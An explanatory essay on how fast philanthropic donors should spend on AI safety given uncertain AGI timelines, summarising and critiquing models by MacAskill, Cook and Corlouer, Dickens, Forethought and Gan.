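His example is a well-educated European in 1600. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. He knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. He also accepted slavery, torture and the subordination of women. He would have done better to pass his money on to us than to try to improve the long-run future himself.

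MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear. Turing and other pioneers of computer science had already identified possible risks from AI. But the idea of nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, population ethics became a serious field after Parfit's 1984 book, and researchers have since learned from the success of deep learning more about what AI safety work should look like. Future donors may learn similarly important things about how resilient civilisation is or how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits. This wouldn't justify saving forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

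Shulman disputes some of this history. Von Neumann and Good, like Turing, discussed advanced AI, and scientists worried about engineered plagues in the first half of the 20th century. An altruist who had looked for such dangers could have found them and started work when hardly anyone else was working on them. He thinks the donor of 1600 should mostly have invested, in a movement and later in financial assets, but could also have supported the growth of science, which might have brought benefits for centuries. Today's donors know more than earlier ones did, but more people are already working on the same problems.

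Mogensen objects that MacAskill compares the present with several past dates but hardly compares those dates with one another. These comparisons show that the present is unusually influential, but not that influence has risen steadily, and a single large jump is a weak basis for predicting another.

Mogensen also finds the definition hard to apply to the past. If we use our own probabilities, as MacAskill specifies, ignorance and moral mistakes didn't reduce the good that people in 1600 could have done. They only made those people less likely to choose the right action. Mogensen considers asking instead how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good. Their beliefs would determine what they chose, and ours would determine how valuable it was. He accepts that this fits most of what MacAskill says.

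Mogensen has more trouble with the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he says people in 1600 might have had great direct influence by shaping a society's values through religion. If investment meant anything done for the sake of distant results, it would include everything done to improve the long-run future, and there would be no choice between investing and spending directly. Mogensen doesn't think the chapter offers a clear alternative. The problem is manageable for money, since a dollar in a share index is plainly different from one that pays a researcher, but it is harder when the researcher's job is to train other researchers.

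Even if direct influence rises over time, saving might not be better. In Mogensen's example, the good that people can do by investing has risen just as fast and has always equalled the good they can do by spending. That history would suggest that spending and investing are equally good today. Likewise, if H is 2 over 20 years but G × S is only 0.5, perhaps because AGI is likely to make savings useless, then G × S × H is 1 and the donor gains nothing by waiting.

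### What AI progress adds

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in ways that may make it more influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone. The economy is small compared with a future interstellar one, so a given sum is a larger share of the total. Almost anyone can also communicate instantly with anyone else. He thinks these features should make people considerably more inclined to believe that the present is a hinge. But extra planets would give little protection from hostile AI, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimated for this century. Humanity may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, in which case that whole period would be unusual.

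He finds the speed of economic and technological growth more persuasive. The world economy grows by around 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present rate can't last. A civilisation developing technology quickly is also more likely to discover the few inventions that decide its future. But this doesn't single out our century from others in the next few thousand years. Fast change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which reduces the advantage of planning further ahead than others.

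MacAskill last updated the chapter in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. One of his complaints was that the evidence for a near hinge generally didn't come from extrapolating trends. That complaint no longer applies to AGI forecasts, because forecasters who expect AGI within a few years rely heavily on measured trends in what AI systems can do. If AI starts automating research, growth could also speed up sharply within a particular decade, and his strongest argument for a hinge would then apply specifically to that decade rather than to the next few centuries.

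These trends are much weaker evidence about whether AGI would settle the long-run future, or whether an extra dollar could change how it does so. Suppose a donor raises her probability of AGI within ten years from 10% to 60% and leaves her answers to those two questions unchanged. Her probability of a near hinge also rises sixfold. This makes almost no difference if she started at 1 in 100 million, but a rise from 5% to 30% could easily change when she spends her money. Recent AI progress therefore matters most to people who never accepted the extreme prior.

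MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, gives lock-in a larger role. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the book relies on the claims that society is fairly plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends towards "early plasticity, later rigidity". The critic considers all three contentious. The third claim, if right, limits the argument from growing knowledge, because later donors may understand the world much better and still be unable to change it.

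### A hinge now, a hinge soon and a hinge that lasts

People who say that we live at the hinge of history can mean that influence is at its highest now, that it will peak soon, or that it will stay high for a long time. These have different consequences for saving. Suppose a donor can earn 5% a year for ten years and has an 80% chance of keeping her money usable, so that G × S is about 1.3. We then multiply this by the change in hingeyness over the ten years. If hingeyness is at its peak now and will halve, the result is 0.65 and she should spend now. If it will double, the result is 2.6 and she should save. If it will stay as high as it is today, the result is 1.3 and saving is still better, even though she is living at the hinge.

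Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, so a donor could agree with him and still invest for fifty years. MacAskill thinks it makes little difference to today's decision whether the most influential time is one century away or ten, since either would be a reason to save. He sees a case for acting now only if our lifetimes are far more influential than later times.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, made a similar point in 2020 about "patient" and "urgent" longtermists. Longtermists give special weight to improving the long-run future, and the urgent ones, unlike the patient ones, expect critical moments within the next few decades. Cotton-Barratt denied that this difference implies that the urgent group should spend or that the patient group should save. Someone who expects a critical moment in thirty years, for example, can save until then. He was slightly more sympathetic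 to saving by the urgent group than by the patient one, though at the time he thought both should spend more at the margin.

He advised even patient donors to spend because he thought much of what looks like spending is really investment. Grants for research, books, training and community building can produce people who later contribute their own money and skills. He thought the best of these projects had brought in resources much faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. He expected only a small part of any influence longtermists have in 2070 to come from money kept in financial investments since 2020.

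As with fundraising, this works as an investment only if the new people share the donor's goals. A good past record also doesn't show that the next grant will do as well, since funders may already have paid for the best projects. Cotton-Barratt accepted that his advice depended on judgements about the available opportunities and that people could reasonably disagree.

The expected date of the hinge affects which investments are worth making. Cotton-Barratt imagined an investment that locks money away for a century and then returns 100,000 times as much, or about 12% a year. It would be excellent for a patient donor but useless to someone who expects the critical moment in thirty years. Better voting systems and less corruption might also take decades to bring benefits. If AGI is two years away, even ordinary research grants can be too slow. A donor could hold cash for an emergency in 2028,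 but a book that needs five years to have an impact would come too late.

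## How an expected date for AGI changes the best spending rate

A quick way to include AGI in the savings problem is to add its yearly probability to the discount rate. For Trammell's lone funder with logarithmic utility, the best spending rate equals the discount rate. Suppose she discounts at 0.5% a year for other reasons, and thinks that AGI has a 13% chance of arriving each year and would make her money useless. She should then spend 13.5% of her capital a year instead of 0.5%.

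This works for a cause like bednets, where each year's spending does good that year. But an AI safety grant in 2027, which pays for research or helps somebody gain the trust of an AI company, does good only if the result is still useful when AGI arrives. The funder therefore has to estimate how much research and trust she will have built up by each possible date, and whether it will be enough. Two models from the early 2020s take this approach. In one, the best spending rate is as high as 35% of capital a year if AGI is near, while in the other it never exceeds 5%.

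### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on s-risks. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal connections or through laws. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

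**dM/dt = rM − x − y**

**dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R**

**dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I**

M is money, R is research and I is influence. x and y are yearly spending on research and on influence. The return r starts at 20% a year, because it includes new donors joining the cause, and falls towards 8.5% over about ten years. The exponent of 0.3 means doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI systems change. Influence halves in under three years, since the companies a funder has access to may fall behind others. c is the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It was 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02, as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

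Research and influence together determine how well prepared the funder is:

**P = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)**

Research and influence can each partly make up for a lack of the other. A funder with no influence would be only 18% as well prepared as one with the same amount of research and an equal amount of influence.

If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well is

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))**

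This S-shaped curve is nearly flat when preparation is poor, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. P₀ is the preparation at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets the steepness. Users can define success themselves, for example as avoiding an existential catastrophe or preventing an s-risk.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so she maximises her chance of success averaged over all the possible dates:

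**U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt**

p(t) comes from her AI timeline and describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t. d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless first. At this rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. Money left over after AGI counts for nothing. In terms of the G × S × H test, S is zero for every dollar that is still in the bank when AGI arrives.

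A computer then searches for a spending schedule that the funder could not improve by moving a dollar between research, influence and savings in any year. The search may miss the best schedule, so the best possible gains are at least as large as those it finds.

### The best rates as of 2022

Cook and Corlouer tried three timelines and three levels of difficulty. In their shortest timeline, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2030. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The chance of success also rises less steeply with preparation in the harder cases. To reach a 50% chance, preparation would have to rise by about 5.5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

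The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over a funder who always spends 4% a year, half of it on research and half on influence.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (37.6%) | 30% (39.3%) | 35% (12.3%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18.4%) | 12% (14.9%) | 8% (5.9%) |
| 2050 | 15% (11.8%) | 10% (12.0%) | 5% (1.6%) |

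The spending rates are approximate, especially in the hard case. For a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer give 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places, and for a 2040 median they give both 8% and 6%. All of these are well above the 1 to 3% a year that they thought AI safety funders were spending at the time. The gains are relative, so a gain of 39.3% would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. The gain is usually 5 to 15% when the comparison is with a funder who spends exactly her investment returns.

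Cook later replaced nearly all the single guesses with ranges and looked for spending rates that do well across many possible worlds. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year, close to the 4% that served as the poor alternative in the table. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary, but they are a useful check on the table. The 30% rate is for somebody who is confident that AGI is near and that the other guesses are right.

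### What advance warning is worth

In the table, the funder gets no warning before AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with a "fire alarm", after which she knows exactly when AGI will come and can quickly spend part of her remaining money. U is 36% higher than without a warning if she can spend 10% of that money over six months, and 56% higher if she can spend 20% over a year. To their surprise, the prospect of a warning also raised the best spending rate beforehand. They guess that this prospect works like a larger starting budget.

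Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy less research in an emergency, so they lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But a lower exponent reduces the return only when the amount spent is a number above 1, so whether the emergency is a worse time to spend depends on the unit of money. If the funder counts in millions, spending $100 million produces 4.0 units of research at the usual exponent and 1.3 at the emergency one. If she counts in billions, the same sum is 0.1, which produces 0.5 units at the usual exponent and 0.9 at the emergency one.

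Cook accepted the criticism but has not recalculated the results. He pointed out that he had counted in millions, which avoids the reversal, and that the main results leave out the warning. He also thought that the main spending rates would be too high if there were many good ways to spend money after a warning, but the published version found the opposite. The 36% and 56% are therefore the least reliable figures in the work. It is still plausible that a warning would help, but it is unclear whether expecting one should raise or lower spending beforehand.

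### When a hard problem favours waiting

In the table, a harder problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is further away. The S-shaped curve can explain why a harder problem sometimes favors saving. Its slope is l × Q × (1 − Q), so one more unit of preparation adds about 250 times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 0.1%. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve gains almost nothing from a small increase in preparation, so she may do better to save until she can afford a large one.

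Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives in four years and a 30% chance that it arrives in 20. A funder can spend all her money in the first four years, which buys 20 units of preparation, or spread it evenly over 20 years. With an exponent of 0.3, spreading the money out buys about 62 units by year 20, but only 12 of them by year four. This assumes for simplicity that her savings earn nothing and old research keeps its value.

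In a hard world, where the chance of success starts at 0.1% and l is 0.1, rushing raises the chance to only 0.7%. Spending slowly raises it to 0.3% if AGI comes early and 32% if it comes late, or 10% on average. She should therefore spend slowly, even though AGI will probably arrive before she has spent most of her money. In an easy world, where the chance starts at 25% and l is 0.2, rushing raises it to 95% and spending slowly to only 86%.

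The best spending rate also depends on her wealth. If she could buy 100 units in the first four years instead of 20, rushing would give her a 96% chance of success even in the hard world, compared with 53% if she spread the money out. Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern. Their funder starts with $4 billion. With $40 billion, she should spend at a much higher rate than with $400 million, because she can soon reach the steep part of the curve. A poor funder should save until she can reach it. If nothing she does this century would get her off the flat part, she has no target to save for and should spend at a steadier rate.

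Cook and Corlouer think a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely bet on it coming late. That bet makes sense only if the chance of success is very low now but rises steeply after an amount of preparation she can reach within a few decades. Other catastrophes must also be unlikely in the meantime, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. Cook and Corlouer give an example in which saving is best even with a 2030 median, but there the chance of success starts at 0.1% and the discount rate is only 0.5%. In their standard hard case, the chance starts at 4%, and a unit of preparation is already worth about 15% as much as at the middle of the curve. With a 2030 median, the best spending rate in that case is 35%.

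A funder also needs to know where she is on the curve. If she thought the easy and hard worlds in the example above were equally likely, rushing and waiting would each give her a 48% chance of success. It is hard to justify a strong belief that the problem is nearly hopeless today but solvable with much more money. Most funders who use the S-shape as a reason to save probably rely on it too heavily.

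In the model, spending fast can be best even if the median date for AGI is 2050, provided that research can't replace influence and influence either soon becomes expensive or fades quickly. A funder who waited would then have plenty of money but no way to get AI companies to use the research she paid for.

### Dickens's model and the money left over

In 2021, the independent researcher Michael Dickens built a simpler model to check whether short timelines are a reason to spend faster at all. His funder starts with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade, she decides how much to spend on AI safety research, and she invests the rest. She knows neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research will make it safe. If she has paid for enough research when it arrives, humanity survives and she can spend her remaining money on other good things. If she hasn't, everyone dies. She therefore maximises

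**the sum over all dates of p(t) × F(R) × log M**

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in that decade, F(R) is the chance that her research so far is enough, and M is the money she has left.

If AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, a funder should spend nothing on research yet. Within a few decades of the median date for AGI, she should spend about 30% of her capital per decade, or roughly 3% a year. If the median date passes without AGI, she should slow down again. With a median 100 years away, she would wait 50 years and then spend about 1% a year. With a median only ten years away, she would spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. Shorter timelines mean faster spending in this model, but even with the shortest one, most of the money stays invested each year.

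The main reason is that the money is still useful after AGI. Suppose the funder has $1,000 million and values survival at the natural logarithm of her remaining capital in millions. Spending half of the money would lower that value from 6.9 to 6.2, or by about a tenth. If the chance of survival is 60% without the extra spending, it would have to rise to 67% to make the spending worthwhile. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money has no use except to raise the chance of survival, so a rise to 61% would be enough if she had no better time to spend it.

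Dickens had tried this assumption too, in an earlier draft that gave no value to leftover money and only minimised the chance of extinction. The best spending rate was then much higher, and under some conditions the funder spent everything. So the two models' results probably differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what money is for after AGI. Dickens changed the draft because he thought it made the question trivial, since a funder who can use her money for only one purpose will obviously spend a lot on it.

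A reader objected that an altruistic funder shouldn't value survival by the logarithm of the money she has left. If a safe AGI could prevent all later catastrophes, the reader argued, the future would be enormously valuable whether she had $500 million left or $1 billion, so she should make survival as likely as possible. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He had chosen the logarithm because a model that allows other uses for money better supports the conclusion that short timelines call for faster spending.

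That is a good defence of his qualitative result, but not of the 5% ceiling, which also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. His formula counts extinction as zero, so the value of survival relative to leftover money depends on the unit in which the funder counts her money. If she counted the same $1,000 million in single dollars, spending half would reduce the logarithm only from 20.7 to 20.0, and would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival from 60% to just over 62%.

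Other assumptions widen the gap. In Dickens's model, a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they can wait for a later decade and then buy a large amount at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a burst of spending is inefficient, which is a reason to start early. Their model also assumes that research and influence fade over time and that influence becomes more expensive.

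The percentages aren't fully comparable either, because Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder's capital grows by 20% a year at first, while Dickens counts only ordinary investment returns. At 20% growth, a funder could spend 12% a year and still get richer. When Cook and Corlouer lowered the growth rate to 5%, the best spending rate fell too, but it remained above both the growth rate and what funders were actually spending.

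### Objections and replies

Trammell read the Cook and Corlouer model quickly and thought its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He thought the approach was largely right for a funder who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose choices don't change what AI companies do. A funder with only part of the budget is in a strategic game with the others, as in his own model of patient and impatient funders. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to count as one funder. He also doubted that their work changes how much effort companies put into safety. The project had begun with s-risks, where there was about one large funder.

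The rates in the table are for all AI safety money together, so a donor with $1 million shouldn't just spend 30% of her own. If everybody else is spending 3% and the best collective rate is 30%, she should give away everything now, because the total would still be too low. If the others are spending too fast, she should save everything.

Cook and Corlouer also assume that diminishing returns to spending are equally steep in every year. They say that funders are in fact short of good projects and of people to assess them, and that both shortages may ease as the field grows. One reader suspected that spending at the rates in the table would do harm, perhaps by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money. The model includes some penalty for haste, since with an exponent of 0.3 a tenfold increase in research spending only doubles the research, but extra spending always helps at least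 a little. If the tenth-best project would make things worse, the best rate is lower than the table shows.

Cook and Corlouer consider the omission of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The model counts only research that the funder pays for, although universities and AI companies also produce some. A user can allow for this only crudely, for example by raising the discount rate to cover the chance that somebody else solves the problem first. Cook and Corlouer argue that the omission does no harm if outsiders do little research, and that the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters if they do a great deal. The omission is therefore a problem mainly in the cases in between, where the funder's money might fill gaps that others leave or duplicate their work.

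Cook and Corlouer also built a version in which the funder has a growing stock of things like skills and trust, and can use them up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In this version, the most intense spending begins after the modal (most likely) date of AGI. One reader found this so strange that he wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer's explanation is that waiting makes sense as long as the movement grows faster than the probability of AGI falls.

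The result is less strange than it sounds, because the timelines have a long tail of late dates. For medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the most likely dates are only about 2024, 2027 and 2033. A funder with a 2030 median who begins her final effort in 2026 starts after the most likely date but before the median. However, the distributions start from a probability of zero, so anyone who thinks AGI could arrive within a year or two should spend faster at the beginning than this version implies.

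All these results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, and sometimes only five.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer started with a budget of $4 billion, a rough estimate of the AI safety share of $32.3 billion in fortunes connected with effective altruism. That budget was soon out of date, because more than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Cook planned an update with less money and shorter timelines.

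Funding for AI safety may soon grow sharply again. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of the funding platform Manifund put spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and expected billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a larger budget raises the best spending rate. The prospect of new money also gives existing donors another reason to spend sooner, since their dollars will be less scarce once it arrives. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal from the months before the 2026 US midterm elections, made this case and argued that a dollar in 2026 could achieve things that a dollar in 2028 could not, partly because politicians were still forming their views on AI. People asking for donations have an obvious reason to stress urgency, but the argument fits the model's assumption that influence becomes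 more expensive.

Timelines have also become shorter. In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2040, the middle case in the table. Now even the table's shortest timeline doesn't look extreme. Someone who held that timeline in 2022 and saw no AGI by the start of 2027 would now have a median of about 2032.

The shortest case in the table has a median AGI date eight years away, so it doesn't show how fast a funder should spend if AGI is two years away. Extending the pattern would give a rate above 35%, but both models assume that money becomes research without delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that under the shortest credible timelines, many preparations may not be ready in time. A funder with very short timelines may therefore have to spend faster and still achieve less with each dollar.

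Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that funders should concentrate on futures in which AI research becomes fully automated nearer to 2035 than 2027. If this happens in 2027, the field will probably have more money than it can use well and too few people who can start work immediately. If it happens later, funders will have had time to build organisations, and they may be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

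Forethought also questions the assumption that, apart from the discount for other catastrophes, success is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. In its note's two sets of estimates, a future without an AI takeover is about 30 to 50% more valuable if the automation happens in 2035 instead of 2027. Extreme concentration of power is more likely if the automation happens early, and authoritarian governments have more influence if it happens much later than 2035. Under Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount, a success eight years later is worth 15% less, so Forethought's estimates would more than offset the discount and favor slower spending. But Forethought calls the note rough, and the estimators say they could easily have reached a different ordering on another day.

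### Newer models

Economists have since built other models of AI risk, but most concern how much society should spend rather than when a donor should spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls for an immediate and substantial increase in spending on AI safety. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* extends work by the economist Charles Jones and finds that the best level of spending roughly doubles even if people are only as altruistic as foreign aid budgets suggest. Dickens's newer rule, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, leaves out investment returns, so it doesn't replace his 2021 model.

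The closest recent work on timing concerns computing power instead of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems advance from automating programming to outperforming top experts. The company divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk.

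Gan finds that the company should do more of its safety work early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. Knowledge gained early protects for the whole remaining period, while computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve. If the company takes the extra computing power from customers and they lose at most 11.5% of the value of their services during those months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project and aren't estimates of the real risk.

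This supports early spending even when resources are growing fast, since the company's computing power doubles every six months. But knowledge never goes out of date in Gan's main case. The chance of avoiding catastrophe also starts at 25% or more, as in Cook and Corlouer's easy case, so the result doesn't cover the hard worlds in which waiting can be better. And early safety work can lose its advantage if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough as AI improves.

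## Saving when the date of AGI is uncertain

A donor who knew that AGI would arrive in three years could plan to spend everything by then, while a donor who knew it would take thirty could invest most of her money for decades. Most donors think both dates are possible, so they need one spending plan that does reasonably well in either case.

### Dividing the money among possible dates

Michael Dickens put much of what he earned at a technology company into a donor-advised fund, and had to decide when to give the money away. He now earns very little, so the fund may be most of what he will ever give. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, he assumes that his money will do no good after AI transforms the world, a point he calls the singularity. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts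 benefit from better information, so spreading donations evenly seems reasonable to someone who doesn't know which matters more.

Since he doesn't know the date, he divides the money among the possible dates according to their probability and spends each portion evenly up to its date. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, half of the money goes out at 20% a year and the other half at 10%. Together that makes 15% of the original capital in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share he gives in year T is

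**g(T) = the sum of p(t) / t over all t ≥ T**

where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t.

Dickens applies this to two smooth distributions with a median of seven years. In both, he would give about 20% of his original capital in the first year and less over time. Five equally likely AGI dates give a similar result. Dates 2, 4, 7, 12 and 25 years away roughly match one of his distributions, a wide log-normal. A donor who spreads each date's 20% portion evenly over the years until that date gives 20% × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/7 + 1/12 + 1/25), or 20.3% of her capital, in the first year. After the second year, the portion for the earliest date has run out, so the 1/2 drops out of the sum.

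| Years | Share of original capital given each year | Share left at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| 3–4 | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| 5–7 | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| 8–12 | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| 13–25 | 0.8% | 0% |

Someone certain that AGI was seven years away would give 14.3% a year. Uncertainty raises the initial rate to 20%, because a possible early date raises the yearly rate more than a possible late date lowers it, but it also leaves a tenth of the money for the years after the twelfth. The initial rate is four times the highest rate in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021), which assumes that leftover money keeps its value after AGI.

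The averaging is the weak point because it doesn't follow from any measure of how much good the gifts do. If each year's giving has logarithmic returns and only gifts made before AGI count, the best plan is to make each year's gift proportional to the chance that AGI hasn't yet arrived. With the same five dates, the donor would give 10% of her capital in each of the first two years and 2% in each year after the twelfth. Dickens's rule starts at twice this rate, although it sounds neutral between early and late giving.

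He also advises donors to recalculate before each gift, since every year without a singularity changes the distribution. Recalculating speeds up giving further. If two years pass and the donor learns nothing else, the remaining dates are 2, 5, 10 and 23 years away, and under the rule she should now give 21% of what she has left, rather than the 17% she had planned for that year.

Dickens leaves out investment returns because at 5% a year, his usual assumption, they would make little difference. One reader thought funds that bet on AI might earn 50 to 100% a year, which would matter a lot. Dickens replied that nobody should extrapolate from a few exceptional years, and that shares which do very well over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, says other people will give more as they become richer and more aware of AI. If he is right,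 that is another reason to give sooner.

### What it is worth to know the date

The donor could also try to work out when AGI will arrive before she settles on a spending plan. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) estimates how much this would help, using the Cook and Corlouer model. It compares a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. If a funder who is nearly certain of the medium timeline becomes nearly certain of the short one and changes her plan accordingly, she raises U, the discounted chance that AGI goes well, by about 40%. The reverse change raises it by about 20%.

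If the funder's credence in the short timeline moves by less than ten percentage points, she gains almost nothing by replanning, and even a move from 40% to 60% gains her little. This is to be expected, because spending slightly faster or slower than the best plan hardly changes the chance of success. As a rule of thumb, halving such an error cuts the resulting loss in the chance of success to a quarter.

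Cook is inconsistent about which large mistake is worse. In his summary, the funder who wrongly expected a medium timeline gains more, but in his discussion the greatest gains go to a funder who is wrongly confident in a short one, especially if making AGI safe is hard. A funder who plans for 2039 may still have most of her money if AGI arrives in 2027, while one who plans for 2027 may have little left for the next twelve years if it doesn't arrive until 2039. Cook trusts these results less than his earlier spending rates and expects the true gains to be smaller. The finding about small changes is more reliable than either percentage.

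It also suggests that a donor with a 50% credence in short timelines shouldn't spend months trying to decide whether the right number is 55%. Cook thought AI safety funders were spending too slowly even for medium timelines. If that's right, they could speed up before settling how short timelines are.

### Where a given effort achieves the most

A dollar may do much more good if AGI comes at one date than if it comes at another. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected impact of some effort, assuming that a particular timeline is the true one. People often argue that short timelines have the highest leverage because fewer people are working on them and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. Forethought replies that this looks at only part of the impact. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V the value of the future if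 humanity avoids one. An effort can then help in two ways:

**takeover impact = (increase in P) × V**

**trajectory impact = P × (increase in V)**

Research on controlling AI systems raises P, and it is worth more if the future it protects is good. Work to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power raises V, but it achieves nothing if AI takes over.

Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, estimated V for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They assumed that nearly all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching such a future requires four things to go right. Each probability in the table is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the steps above it having gone well. Mia's figure comes first and Will's second.

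| Chance of | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
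| V, as Forethought gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, so the table shows a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For 2045, she lowers the American coup risk to 7% but raises the chance of a decisive Chinese lead to 50%.

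Dividing V for 2035 by V for 2027 gives 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will, so the future is worth roughly 30 to 50% more on the medium timeline than on the short one. It is worth 93% more on the medium timeline than on the 2045 timeline by Mia's figures and 58% more by Will's, which Forethought rounds to 55 to 90%. But Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, and correcting this lowers her 93% to about 75%.

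Mia's V is three to five times as high as Will's, mostly because he thinks far fewer people have values that would lead to a near-best future. This doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the row for it makes 2035 only 5 to 8% better than 2027, compared with 14 to 22% for the row on values and 10 to 21% for the row on reflection. Less extreme concentration of power is part of the reason values are better in 2035, but Mia calls her numbers for both values and reflection "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure about reflection. The estimates are best read as an example of how V could change the answer. They also measure only the chance of a near-best future, so a donor who cares mainly about preventing suffering would need a different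 V.

### Why the answer differs for money and people

If V is 30 to 50% higher in 2035 than in 2027, reducing the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would be worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. An effort to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage on the short timeline only if it can reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more on that timeline. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can achieve this larger reduction, because they can start work immediately and few others can.

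If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, funders are less likely to spend all their money in time, because the field could hardly put tens of billions of dollars to good use by then. If AGI comes later, money, researchers and knowledge can all grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six over eight years. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the problem, and might solve it without the movement's help.

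Forethought's argument is strongest for very large sums. A donor with $1 million only needs to find one good organisation that is short of money this year, not a whole field that can absorb $10 billion.

For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favors timelines as long as 2045. It thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI comes late, because more people will have worked on the problem and progress after AI research is automated will probably be slower than if AGI came early. However, today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align with human values than later systems. It is also unclear whether people could improve V more by 2045. They would understand the problem better, but the AI safety community might have lost access to the leading developers, particularly if governments or Chinese companies were in charge by then.

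### Ord's case for a broad distribution

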